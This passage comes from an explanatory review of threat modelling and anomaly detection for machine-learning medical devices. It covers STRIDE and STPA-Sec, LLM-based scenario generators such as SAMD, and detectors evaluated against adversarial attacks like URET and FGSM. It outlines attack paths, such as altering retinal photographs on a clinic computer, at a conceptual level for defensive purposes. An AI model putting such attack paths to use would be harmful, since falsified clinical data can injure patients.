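None of the incident data above includes a case of an attacker feeding false data to a clinical ML model. Elnawawy and colleagues mention "security breaches" in pacemakers, but their examples are a recall and a precaution revealed in 2013 by former US Vice President Dick Cheney, whose implant had its wireless functions disabled in case someone used them to kill him.

Ransomware has repeatedly disrupted healthcare. A 2017 attack affected medical devices from at least two manufacturers, according to GAO. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes health payments, and stole data, according to GAO's *Healthcare Cybersecurity* (2024). MeriTalk's summary of GAO's findings on attacks against the health sector lists cancelled surgeries and radiology appointments, and patients who could not get emergency care.

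In RunSafe's survey, 24% of organisations reported attacks affecting medical devices in the past year. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 80% of these cases had a moderate or significant impact on patients, such as delayed imaging or postponed procedures. Healthcare Innovation reports that 41% of respondents had experienced a network intrusion that required them to isolate devices. These answers describe lost access to equipment. An ML engine cut off from its scanner gives no result, which can delay treatment but is a different failure from giving a wrong result that looks convincing.

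GAO described incidents affecting medical devices as "not common" in 2023, which seems to conflict with the 24% in RunSafe's survey. Part of the difference may come from what each source counted. GAO relied partly on health department data showing that device vulnerabilities were not among the most common ways for attackers to get into hospitals. A hospital that lost its scanners after someone opened a malicious email could truthfully report an attack that affected its devices, even though the attacker did not get in through one. RunSafe also sells security products for devices, and its respondents may have interpreted the question broadly.

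Attacks shown in laboratories may be absent from hospital records mainly because injecting false data, unlike ransomware, usually offers no obvious financial gain. Someone who wanted to harm a particular patient would have a motive, but such people are probably rare and might find an easier method.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred than it would be for ransomware. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's files have to reveal the attack to demand payment. Someone who altered a patient's glucose readings would have good reason to hide it, and the only trace might be a MAUDE report of a sensor that read too high.

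## How is a threat model of the whole system built?

To learn which flaws could change a patient's result, analysts have to trace each one along the data path to the model, and from the model to the patient, because a list of vulnerable products doesn't show this. They can start with a drawing of the system and ask what could go wrong at each part, usually with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft. Or they can start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to its possible causes, as in STPA-Sec.

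### Drawing the system

Data flow diagrams, the main drawing tool in the playbook from MITRE and MDIC, need only five symbols, one each for running code, stored data, data flows, trust boundaries and external entities. An external entity is anything the manufacturer doesn't control. A trust boundary has to be a closed outline, because a single line across the page can hide a flow that goes around it.

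Even a simple product raises questions about what to include in the diagram. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, supplies the client program, but the clinic owns the computer it runs on. A diagram that shows the client but not the computer might look complete, and the people using it would have no reason to ask which version of Windows the clinic runs.

Vague labels on a diagram can also hide weaknesses. The playbook includes some deliberately flawed diagrams of how images from SNAP, a fictional scanner, reach the hospital's systems. One shows that a computer validates the scan data, but not how. If it uses a CRC32 checksum, a short number calculated from the data, it will catch accidental damage but not an attack, because anyone who alters the image can calculate a matching checksum. The playbook also suggests that manufacturers leave the hospital's firewalls out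 of their first analysis, since they can't be sure the firewalls will be there.

### Six kinds of threat

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat. All six could affect a retinal screening system.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in retinal screening |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | Another computer poses as the clinic's and submits photographs |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Malicious software alters a photograph before the client sends it |
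| Repudiation | Denying an action | A clinic denies that it submitted a photograph |
| Information disclosure | Exposing restricted data | An outsider sees patients' photographs |
| Denial of service | Blocking legitimate use | A flood of requests stops the server from returning results |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that the user should not have | One clinic's account can open another clinic's results |

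False data injection normally involves tampering or spoofing, but the other threats can be steps towards it. For example, an attacker may need elevated privileges on the clinic's computer before they can alter a photograph.

Analysts often apply STRIDE to one element of the diagram at a time. All six threats can apply to running code. The usual mapping lists tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for both data flows and stored data, and some organisations add repudiation for stored data. It lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities. MITRE and MDIC explain that other threats to an external entity may be difficult to model because a manufacturer may not know how someone else's equipment works inside.

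That shortcut can leave out important attacks on peripheral devices. If analysts treat the retinal camera as an external entity, the mapping prompts them to ask whether something could pose as the camera, but not whether someone could tamper with the real one. A compromised camera that sends altered photographs under its own name isn't spoofing, so analysts could overlook it.

The playbook describes the mapping as an aid to discussion, not a strict rule, and its own example departs from it. The table for the fictional ankle monitor lists tampering threats to the app store and the clinician's computer, although both are external entities. The table also helps reveal gaps. A first round of brainstorming found no repudiation or information disclosure threats to the monitor, which the playbook describes as a sign that the analysts should look again.

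STRIDE produces a list of separate threats and doesn't show how an attacker might get from one to the next. Attack trees show these paths, branching from an attacker's first action to its possible consequences, or from an unwanted outcome back to the conditions it requires. Safety engineers draw similar trees for equipment failures and attach a probability to each branch. MITRE and MDIC advise against doing this for attacks, because nobody has an effective way to calculate the probability that a person will attack.

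Analysts who don't know how attackers behave can consult ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of methods seen in real attacks. It separates tactics, such as obtaining a password, from the techniques that achieve them. The playbook recommends the mobile version for phone apps and the industrial version for devices with built-in operating systems. MITRE also runs ATLAS, a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including evasion and data poisoning. For the retinal system, ATT&CK would help analysts identify ways someone might take over the clinic's computer, and ATLAS would help them identify how an altered photograph might cause the model to give a wrong result.

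### What DREAD, FMEA and CVSS score

STRIDE sorts threats into categories but doesn't rank them. Manufacturers use other methods to decide which ones to deal with first.

DREAD, also from Microsoft, rates a threat on five scales: the damage it could do, how reliably an attacker could reproduce it, how easy it is to exploit, how many users it affects and how easily someone could discover it. The overall score is usually the average.

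Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from safety engineering. Analysts list the ways each component could fail and the effect of each failure. They commonly rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. In an invented example, a glucose meter that sometimes reads too high gets 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, for a score of 216 out of 1,000. Two teams could easily rate the same failure differently.

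The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a single vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw and what exploiting it would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Optional ratings adjust the score for changes over time and for where the product is used.

### Do these methods miss peripheral devices?

Elnawawy and colleagues (2024) argue that none of these methods is adequate for connected ML-enabled devices. DREAD, they write, doesn't show how a weakness in one component threatens the whole system. FMEA examines failures one component at a time and doesn't follow a false reading through to the model's prediction. CVSS would rate a loss of service in a glucose management system the same as one on an ordinary website, although the first could kill someone. They object that STRIDE "does not account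 for adversaries exploiting peripheral devices" and puts every way of altering data under tampering, without showing how the attacker did it.

The objection to STRIDE is too strong. The method applies to whatever is in the diagram, so analysts who draw the glucose meter, the phone and the links between them can consider tampering at each one and list each threat separately, even if all of them come under the same heading. The playbook's ankle monitor diagram includes the patient's phone, and the playbook lists giving incorrect readings to the monitor's control software as a tampering threat.

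A more recent threat model partly supports this reply. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a healthcare system that monitors patients remotely. Their diagram has 10 processes and 25 data flows. Five of the processes are on the patient's side: three sensors (for blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen), a controller that collects their readings, and a phone app. The readings go to a central healthcare system, which queries a model and returns the model's prediction to doctors and patients.

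Jaal and Bahsi's analysis shows how STRIDE can cover machine learning. Under tampering, they identified altering the query that carries patient data to the model as an evasion attack. Under information disclosure, they noted that someone who collected enough queries and predictions could copy the model and use the copy to prepare that attack. They found 18 threats in all, 8 specific to machine learning and 10 conventional.

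However, all 18 threats concern the ML parts of the system, including the data that go in and out of them. The sensors and phone are in the diagram, but the analysis lists no threats to them. A false reading from a compromised blood sugar sensor would pass through the phone and central system and enter the model in a query that nobody had tampered with. The study also assumes that one organisation develops the model, and it leaves products bought from other companies for later work. Four experts agreed that the threats were relevant, but they came from the researchers' own professional networks, and their agreement can't show that the list is complete.

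Jaal and Bahsi also criticise an earlier study for drawing an AI model as an external entity, because that choice hides the threats of tampering and information disclosure. A manufacturer that draws a peripheral such as a camera or glucose meter as an external entity will miss the same threats.

The other objections in the 2024 paper are also partly about how people use the methods. CVSS has an environmental rating that lets a hospital give more weight to loss of service on a device that keeps someone alive. Elnawawy and colleagues mention this rating but consider its use inconsistent. FMEA worksheets often include a column for the effect on the whole system, but the method still handles one failure at a time, so it is poorly suited to combinations of flaws.

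The paper's table comparing the methods contains two doubtful entries. It lists CVSS as ignoring how easy a flaw is to fix, but CVSS version 3 has an optional rating for whether a fix exists. It also lists DREAD as considering "detectability", which the paper defines so that easier detection means lower risk. DREAD's discoverability scale instead assigns higher risk to flaws that attackers can find more easily.

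STRIDE, DREAD and FMEA allow a manufacturer to include peripherals but don't require it. The published security assessment of IDx-DR covered the software and left out the camera, and a team using any of these methods could do the same. The 2024 paper is therefore more convincing about how manufacturers apply the methods than about what the methods can do.

### Starting from the harm

STPA-Sec makes peripherals harder to overlook because the analysis begins with what could happen to the patient. It is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Both methods treat an accident as a failure of control. The parts of a system send each other commands and feedback, and harm can follow when nothing keeps those commands within safe limits. False feedback can therefore be as dangerous as a faulty part.

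Hallajiyan and colleagues list five steps in their 2026 paper:

1. Identify the losses that nobody is willing to accept.
2. Identify the hazards, the situations that could lead to those losses.
3. List the control actions, the commands and decisions that affect what happens.
4. Work out when each control action would be unsafe.
5. Set constraints that keep a hazardous situation from leading to a loss.

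They expect manufacturers to manage the first three steps with their knowledge of the product and of clinical work. The last two steps also require security expertise, which medical ML developers often lack.

Past accidents can suggest hazards that the design team hasn't thought of. Mitra and colleagues pair STPA-Sec with a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory, which works back from a reported incident to the controls that failed. Some of these researchers had earlier applied it to more than 10,000 adverse event reports about surgical robots, covering 14 years, and ranked the most important causes. A manufacturer could do the same with reports about older devices that perform the same task as its new one.

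### The retinal screening system, step by step

For IDx-DR, the most serious loss is that a patient goes blind from a treatable disease. Lesser losses include unnecessary specialist appointments for healthy people and a clinic that can't screen anyone.

The main hazard is that a patient with diabetic eye disease leaves the clinic believing they don't need treatment. This happens even without an attack, because the software misses some cases. An attacker could make it happen to a chosen patient, or to far more patients than the clinic expects.

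The control actions include the software's three possible results and the clinician's decision to act on them. Analysts using STPA ask whether each action would be harmful if it were missing, came in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, stopped too soon, or went on too long. Most of the danger here comes from a result that is wrong for the patient.

| Result | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
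| Refer to an eye specialist | The patient has the disease and doesn't get this result, or a healthy patient gets it |
| Screen again in 12 months | The patient has the disease |
| Image quality insufficient | The photographs are usable, and the patient gives up and goes home without a result |

The next task is to explain how an unsafe result could arise. Suppose the clinician sees "screen again in 12 months" for a patient who has the disease. The model may have misclassified a genuine photograph. The photograph may belong to someone else, because staff mixed up two patients or an attacker swapped their files. Someone may also have altered the photograph between the camera and the server, or changed a correct result on its way back.

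The last explanation is easy to miss in an analysis focused on the model's inputs. The result returns to the same clinic computer that sent the photographs. An attacker who controls that computer may not need to mislead the model if they can change what the clinician sees. The clinic and the server would then hold different results for the same patient, which could expose the attack if anyone compared them.

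One attack path, at the level of detail a design team needs, would be:

1. An attacker gains control of the clinic's computer.
2. Malicious software alters a patient's photographs before the client program sends them.
3. The server accepts them as an ordinary submission from a genuine clinic.
4. The analysis software finds no disease and returns "screen again in 12 months".
5. The clinician follows the result, and the disease goes untreated for a year.

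The second and third steps lead to the constraint that IDx-DR must not issue a result unless it can confirm that the photographs are the ones the camera took of that patient. The system could meet most of this constraint if the camera added a digital signature to each photograph and the server checked it. The clinic's computer could still delay or delete a photograph, but couldn't alter one without invalidating the signature.

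This design would need the camera manufacturer's cooperation. It wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the camera, and a signature can't show that a member of staff selected the right patient. It also doesn't protect the route back, which needs a second constraint, such as having clinicians confirm results on a device that doesn't depend on the clinic's imaging computer.

Hallajiyan and colleagues suggest different measures for IDx-DR in their scenario about a flaw in a DICOM viewer. The manufacturer could make the model more resistant to altered images, authenticate the DICOM metadata, require secure local networks or restrict the use of that viewer. If only the metadata were authenticated, an attacker could still change the image, so any check has to cover both. Requiring a secure network is close to a practice that MITRE and MDIC warn against in their playbook. A manufacturer that simply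 tells customers to use a secure network passes the risk to them without explaining what they need to defend against.

STPA-Sec takes longer to learn than STRIDE's six-item checklist, and Jaal and Bahsi chose STRIDE partly because people with different backgrounds can easily use it together. The papers that apply STPA-Sec to ML-enabled devices don't compare it with STRIDE on the same product, so they can't show that it finds more threats. A team could reasonably use both, with a data flow diagram to check that nothing is missing and STPA-Sec to decide which threats could hurt someone.

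### SAM and MedAIScout

The slowest part of STPA-Sec is working out how an attacker could cause each unsafe action. Older software tools mostly help analysts keep records. WebSTAMP, for example, has been used in a published analysis of a glucose monitor and insulin pump. It offers guiding questions, but its users still have to rely on their own knowledge of vulnerabilities.

SAM, which Hallajiyan and colleagues presented in 2024, automates more of the work. The analyst adapts the six-part layout to the product, then answers two questionnaires. The first covers each peripheral's compatibility requirements, such as Bluetooth. The second covers the peripheral's technical characteristics, including its operating system, firmware and susceptibility to electromagnetic interference, and the people who enter and check the data. SAM searches for matching CVE records, then uses a language model to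 describe how an attacker could exploit a flaw to mislead the ML engine. SAM doesn't carry out all of STPA-Sec, because the analyst has to supply the hazards and unsafe control actions.

The team tried SAM on d-Nav, the insulin advice app, and ABMD, the bone density software. It identified six possible weak points in d-Nav and nine in ABMD. Hallajiyan and colleagues say that SAM retrieved all the relevant CVE records, with 593 for d-Nav's Wi-Fi link and 541 for an Ethernet link used with ABMD. But the searches used only the words "wifi" and "Ethernet", so they returned every record that mentioned them, whatever the product, and an analyst would still have to pick out the few relevant ones.

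The researchers also checked the attack descriptions by hand, using one scenario per device. Depending on the language model, they judged 90% to 96% of the steps correct for d-Nav and 84% to 92% for ABMD. These scores mean less than they seem to, because the ABMD scenario relied on the flaw in the driver for 1990s laptop cards. Its steps may follow logically from that flaw, but the description isn't useful if the flaw isn't on the data path.

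Using SAM requires knowing which attacks might work against a device's model, but manufacturers often keep the type of model secret. MedAIScout, a separate tool from an overlapping team, is meant to fill this gap. Mitra and colleagues explain that it first takes a description of the device and infers the likely ML technique from similar devices in published research. It then searches for papers about attacks on that technique and uses a language model to separate attacks during training from attacks during use. In a test on five FDA-authorised devices, it found relevant weaknesses for four.

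A relevant paper may still describe an unsuitable attack. For d-Nav, the tools suggested model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to infer private information. That could help an attacker learn about a patient, but it wouldn't change an insulin dose. The resulting scenario has nine steps. In the summary by Mitra and colleagues, the attacker alters the glucose reading in step five but doesn't calculate the false value until step six. A person reading the list would notice that the order is wrong, but a manufacturer with hundreds of such lists might not read them all closely.

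### How SAMD works

SAMD, from the 2026 paper by Hallajiyan and colleagues, replaces most of the questionnaires with automatic reading of documents. It has three modules.

The technology identifier reads FDA summaries and user guides and picks out the names of technologies, such as operating systems, communication protocols and software libraries. It combines the answers of two language-processing models. To remove invented answers, it discards any name that doesn't appear word for word in the documents.

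The vulnerability finder searches the CVE catalogue for each technology and takes the 10 newest records. It then prompts GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to answer yes or no on whether an attacker could plausibly use each flaw to insert, alter or fake data that the ML engine uses. The prompt includes an instruction to reject flaws that would only expose information or stop the device from working. This suits the tool's purpose, but it also removes flaws that would let an attacker read a patient's data and use it to prepare more believable false readings.

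The scenario generator gives a language model the system description, the data flow, the vulnerability and an attack on the device's type of ML model. It instructs the language model to write a scenario, without code or commands, in five fixed stages: reconnaissance, gaining access, gaining higher privileges, carrying out the attack, and the effect on the patient. Analysts can then discard scenarios that the design already prevents and look for constraints that would block the others.

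### How well SAMD performed

Hallajiyan and colleagues tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. They report that it found every technology named in the documents, selected relevant CVE records with 63.2% precision and wrote scenarios with 95.3% accuracy. The table gives the counts behind these figures. The counts in the last column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Device | Technologies found | CVE records selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios accepted |
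|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | 11 | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| KIDScore D3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | 5 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **30** | **57** | **36** | **32** |

The technology identifier found all 30 technologies, but only from what manufacturers had made public. For ABMD, it found an operating system and one software library or data source, and the paper reports no communication protocol in the documents. Two years earlier, an analyst using SAM had listed several Wi-Fi and Ethernet links for the same product, as well as the image archive and the gateway. A manufacturer with full design documents would get more out of SAMD than an outsider.

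The vulnerability finder retrieved 165 CVE records and selected 57. The researchers confirmed 36 of these, a precision of 63.2%. For d-Nav and Oxehealth Vital Signs, more than half of the selected records were wrong.

A tool like this can also reject records that it should have kept. The researchers checked a random 22 of the 108 rejected records and found no mistakes, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 13% of the rejections were wrong, a sample of 22 would contain no mistakes about one time in 20. SAMD would then have missed roughly a dozen vulnerabilities and found only about three-quarters of the relevant ones among the records it retrieved.

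The 95.3% accuracy is an average of the five devices' percentages, so KIDScore D3's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Overall, the judges accepted 32 of the 36 scenarios, or 89%. The paper calculates its other headline figure, precision, by pooling the records from all the devices instead of averaging.

The 89% figure reflects favourable conditions, because the scenario generator received only the 36 records that people had already confirmed. Without that check, SAMD would have written 57 scenarios, including 21 about flaws that the researchers considered irrelevant. At most 32 of the 57 (56%) would have been both relevant and acceptable to the judges.

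Two other language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the scenarios. A scenario passed only if both models accepted every step. They checked whether the text was consistent with the system description and the CVE record, but nobody tried the attacks on equipment. A consistent scenario could still be wrong if the description left out part of the data path or the CVE record concerned a product that no clinic used.

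People checked only five scenarios, one per device, to choose between three language models. GPT-4o did best, with 96.2% of its steps correct. Whole scenarios can be correct less often than individual steps. If a scenario had five steps, each with an independent 96.2% chance of being correct, it would have only about an 82% chance of containing no error.

These five scenarios also weren't typical of what SAMD finds. Four used CVE records, one from 2019, two from 2023 and one from 2024. The fifth was about human error or interference and used none. Of the 36 vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed, 35 were from 2025, so at least three of the four CVE records weren't on the confirmed list.

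### Does SAMD save time?

Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person needs 2 minutes to judge each CVE record and 10 minutes to write a scenario for each relevant one. SAMD selected 22 of IDx-DR's 54 records, so the manual work would take 2 × 54 + 10 × 22 = 328 minutes, or about five and a half hours. The paper reports that SAMD took 191.64 seconds.

That doesn't match the paper's own estimate that SAMD takes 5 seconds per record and 12 seconds per scenario. At those rates, IDx-DR would take 5 × 54 + 12 × 22 = 534 seconds, almost three times as long as reported. KIDScore D3's single selected record should also have taken longer, at least 17 seconds rather than the reported 8.74. Perhaps the software handled several requests at once, or the rates are rough upper estimates.

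Either way, SAMD is much faster than a person. The larger omission is the time needed to check its work. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the final output because mistakes in healthcare can be serious. At 2 minutes each, checking the 22 records selected for IDx-DR would take 44 minutes, not counting the time to read the scenarios. Even with those 44 minutes added, SAMD would save several hours.

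### What an automated search leaves out

SAMD considers only the 10 newest records for each technology. This keeps the analysis up to date but works badly for old equipment, which is common in hospitals. If a clinic has a Windows 7 computer that nobody has updated since 2018, the flaws most useful to an attacker could be several years old, and a search for the newest Windows records might return none of them. For widely used software such as Android, the 10 newest records may cover only a few days. A better search would use the exact software version and include every flaw that the customer might not have fixed.

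The language models in the study are also several generations old. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and selected the CVE records, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in both tasks. They wouldn't help with records the search never retrieved or technologies missing from the documents.

A search of the CVE catalogue can't find a flaw that nobody has reported. MITRE and MDIC therefore recommend that analysts often assume an attacker can break into a component, even if it has no known vulnerability, and then ask what would happen next. For the retinal system, analysts could assume that an attacker already controls the clinic's computer. The attack path and the constraint on altered photographs would be the same, and the manufacturer could start on the design without first finding a matching CVE record.

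## Can false data be detected before the model uses it?

An ML engine can catch some false data by checking whether its inputs are plausible. The simplest checks compare a reading with fixed limits, and the most complex use machine learning to recognise unusual patterns. These checks work best against careless attackers. Researchers have rarely tested them against attackers who know about the checks and adapt to them, and the few results are mixed. False alarms are also a problem, because if attacks are rare, most of the readings that even a fairly accurate detector flags will be genuine.

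### Limits on a reading and its rate of change

A range check rejects values that no patient could have. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) uses limits of 20 to 300 beats per minute for heart rate and 32 to 42.5°C for body temperature. The limits must be wide enough to accept the extreme readings of very ill patients, so they also let most false readings through. In the 2024 glucose experiment, every false value was within the range recorded in real patients.

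A rate check rejects readings that change too fast. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety system for automated insulin delivery that limits planned changes in glucose to a rise of 3 mg/dL or a fall of 5 mg/dL per unit of time. If those limits are per minute, a jump from 90 to 250 mg/dL between two readings five minutes apart would be more than ten times too fast. But an attacker who raised the readings gradually could get from 90 to 250 in under an hour without exceeding the limit.

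Where the check runs also matters. When Bird and colleagues falsified a CGM's readings, the attack sometimes lapsed and let true values through, so the reported glucose dropped and rose again. The sensor's safeguards didn't respond to these jumps, but the insulin software received the altered readings, and a check there on how fast glucose was changing might have.

### Comparing sensors

A false reading can be plausible by itself but inconsistent with the patient's other readings. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a blood oxygen level below 90% in a stable patient whose heart rate and breathing are normal. Comparing readings can detect false data from an attacker who controls one sensor and knows little about the others.

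Detection works less well against an attacker who can alter several signals together. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a set of test recordings for detectors, includes attacks that replay signals or change their speed while keeping them consistent with each other. These attacks evaded every detector tested and suppressed alarms that the true signals would have triggered.

Sensors are useful checks on each other only if an attacker would have to compromise them separately. If heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation all reach the ML engine through the same bedside monitor, someone who controls the monitor can change all three. A finger-prick result that the patient types into a phone is a better check on a continuous glucose monitor, unless the attacker also controls the phone.

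### Predicting the next reading

If the ML engine has a patient's recent glucose readings and insulin doses, it can predict the next glucose reading and compare it with the one that arrives. The prediction may come from equations that describe how insulin affects glucose, or from a model trained on data.

A single large error could be ordinary noise, so some detectors add up errors over time. Zhou and colleagues used a cumulative sum:

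*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + |*x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*)| − *b*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the reading, *x̂*(*t*) is the prediction, and *b* is an allowance for normal error. The detector raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. Suppose *b* is 5 mg/dL and the threshold is 30. If each reading is 25 above its prediction, *S* grows by 20 each time and passes the threshold at the second reading. If each is only 5 above, *S* stays at zero.

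In simulations, this method detected every attack on the sensor when the threshold was low enough. An attacker who made large changes could avoid detection for only a few readings. Small changes didn't alter the insulin doses enough to cause harm, so the detector didn't need to catch them. However, Zhou and colleagues left more advanced sensor attacks for later work.

A slow attack might be harder to detect than a sudden one, because the detector bases each prediction on earlier readings. Once it has accepted a few false readings that are slightly too high, its next prediction will probably be too high as well. An independent measurement would interrupt this drift.

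### Learned anomaly detectors

A learned anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags inputs that differ from them, without needing equations that describe the patient's body. Some detectors also learn from examples of attacks.

DSTAN-Med detects false data using two components, one that looks for inconsistencies between sensors and one that looks for unusual changes over time. Hasan and colleagues tested it by adding artificial attacks to recordings from intensive care patients and people with wearable sensors. DSTAN-Med detected 68% to 73% of the mildest attacks, depending on the dataset. Two older methods, isolation forest and one-class SVM, detected less than 40%.

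The precision of 84% to 88% would be much lower in a hospital, because attacks were very common in the test data. Each reading had a 5% chance of starting an attack, which lasted up to 10 readings at the mildest level. The detector judged windows of 15 readings, so over 60% of them would have contained an attack.

DSTAN-Med also has a filter that cancels an alarm if every reading is within its range and no reading has changed too fast. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker could also use it to suppress real ones. Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the patient's condition to deceive anyone while staying within the limits. That seems too optimistic, since someone who had compromised the patient's phone might have that knowledge. The paper also reports that the filter raised the detection rate from 88.4% to 88.6%. A filter that only cancels alarms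 can't catch more attacks, so the difference is probably random variation between training runs.

*Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns* (Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues, 2022) examines changes to insulin doses rather than glucose readings. The study used 225,780 log entries from the pumps and CGMs of 13 adults and 34 children, and simulated how each patient's glucose would respond to a false dose. The detection system caught overdoses, the more urgent danger, much better than underdoses, and it performed worse for children than for adults.

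Separate models trained on adults' and children's data were best at detecting overdose attacks, while one model trained on everyone's data was best at detecting underdose attacks.

### ROAST and its 2025 forerunner

Elnawawy and colleagues trained detectors only on data from patients who seemed harder to attack. A detector trained on many different patients may learn a range of normal readings so broad that false readings fall within it. If one patient's glucose is often high, for example, the detector may accept false high readings from every patient.

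Elnawawy and colleagues first tested training detectors only on the patients who were hardest to attack in *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), using the 12 people in the OhioT1DM dataset and the attack tool URET. Training on the three hardest-to-attack patients instead of all 12 increased the detection rate by 27.5% for one detector and 16.8% for another. A third detector already caught every attack. Training on three patients chosen at random didn't work as well, so the benefit didn't come just from using less data.

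*ROAST*, which appeared in March 2026 and was later revised, extended the method to more patients, attacks and detectors. Elnawawy and colleagues began by simulating an attack on every patient and calculating its impact at each moment:

*R*(*t*) = Σ *Sᵢ* · *Zᵢ*(*t*)

*Zᵢ*(*t*) is the squared difference between the true and false values of vital sign *i*. *Sᵢ* is a weight that reflects how strongly that vital sign is associated with the outcome the model predicts. The weight for glucose was 10.78, so changing a reading from 90 to 130 mg/dL gives an impact of 10.78 × 40² = 17,248. Changing it from 90 to 250 gives an impact 16 times as large.

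Each patient's impact scores form a sequence over time. The researchers compared these sequences using dynamic time warping, which can match similar patterns that occur at different times. They divided the patients into two groups and called the group with the lower typical impact "less vulnerable". They then trained the detectors on equal amounts of genuine and attacked data from that group. The attacked data was meant to keep the detectors from learning too narrow a definition of normal.

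The score is a doubtful measure of vulnerability. The attack changed only one vital sign in each dataset, so every patient in a dataset had the same weight *S*, and the grouping depended only on how far the attack moved each patient's readings. The 2025 study had instead measured how far the attack moved the model's predictions, which is closer to what vulnerability means. Still, for the glucose data, both methods selected the same three patients.

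### How much did ROAST help?

The researchers used five detectors:

- k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which flags data far from its closest matches in the training set
- one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the training data
- MAD-GAN, which uses a pair of competing neural networks to learn how several signals change together
- Deep SVDD, which uses a neural network to group the training data tightly and flags data outside the group
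- an LSTM autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each sequence and flags those it rebuilds badly

They also used four attacks. One, URET, is the black-box attack from the glucose experiment. The other three are white-box attacks, which use the model's internal workings to calculate how to change each input. FGSM makes one change in the direction that increases the model's error, PGD makes several smaller ones, and C&W searches for a small change that causes a large error.

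The main results cover the first three detectors with URET and FGSM. The table shows each dataset's largest improvement under URET over training on genuine data from all patients.

| Dataset | Model's task | Patients used for training | Largest gain in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Predict glucose | 3 of 12 | 27.8% (kNN) |
| MIMIC | Predict death | 889 of 13,000 | 89.8% (one-class SVM) |
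| PhysioNet CinC | Predict sepsis | 11,299 of 40,336 | 3.13% (one-class SVM) |

The average gain was 16.2% under URET and 3.93% under FGSM. These are relative gains, so a detector that went from catching 50% of attacks to 58.1% would have improved by 16.2%. The URET average covers nine combinations of dataset and detector, and would be about 7% without the largest gain, 89.8%. Under FGSM, kNN improved by 9.9% and one-class SVM by 1.88%, while MAD-GAN didn't change.

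Leaving most patients out of training did not, on average, make the detectors worse at protecting them. Across all the datasets, attacks and detectors, the detection rate for the "more vulnerable" patients rose from 65% to 71%, almost the same as for the others.

*ROAST* also tested whether its method worked against attacks other than the one used to group the patients. The average detection rate was 71% when the two attacks differed, compared with 73% when they matched. Against PGD, however, *ROAST* caught 62% of attacks, fewer than the 65% caught by detectors trained on genuine and attacked data from all patients.

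The FGSM groupings are hard to interpret. FGSM changes each glucose reading by a fixed 20 mg/dL, so unless the researchers restricted some of the changes, every patient would have the same impact score.

*ROAST* reduced training time by 88.3% on average, not counting the initial work of simulating attacks and grouping patients. For OhioT1DM, the simulation took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours in total. Training MAD-GAN took 7 minutes instead of 29, so the manufacturer would have to retrain it about 14 times to save those five hours.

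### The alarm threshold

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine readings. For at least four of the five detectors, Elnawawy and colleagues chose settings that would flag about half of the training data.

In the comparison group, all the training data were genuine. If new readings resembled the training data, these detectors would flag about half of them. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) produces about 288 readings a day, so the patient would get about 144 false alarms daily.

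In *ROAST*, half of the training data came from attacks, and the detector has to flag half of the data in total. For every attack it missed, it would therefore flag one genuine reading. A detector that caught 72% of the attacks in its training data would flag 28% of the genuine readings, or about 81 a day.

These figures describe the training data, and results on new patients could differ. The detectors' settings suited an experiment in which half the data came from attacks, but they would be unusable in a real glucose monitor. They also make the gains harder to interpret, because the two sets of detectors may have had different false alarm rates. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until both sets flagged the same share of genuine readings, then see which caught more attacks.

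Precision gives some idea of how common false alarms were. Under URET, it fell in only one of the nine combinations, by about 5%. Under FGSM, kNN's precision fell from 60% to 39%, while one-class SVM's stayed near 54%. If half the test data came from attacks, flagging readings at random would have given a precision of 50%.

MAD-GAN's precision of 99.96% under FGSM doesn't by itself show that it worked much better, because a detector that flagged everything would get the same result if almost all the test sequences contained an attack. Judging this requires the share of genuine sequences that MAD-GAN flagged, which the paper doesn't report.

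### What happens when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of false readings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and one reading in 10,000 is false. These numbers are invented, but the first two would be good results by the standards of the studies above.

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) that takes 288 readings a day produces 10,000 in about five weeks. If one of them is false, a detector that catches 95% of false readings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones will probably catch it, but it will also flag about 500 of the 9,999 genuine readings. Its precision is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 499.95), or about 0.2%, so only about one alarm in 530 is real. The patient gets about 14 false alarms a day (288 × 0.05).

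For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine reading in 10,500. That would be one false alarm roughly every five weeks, which a patient might tolerate.

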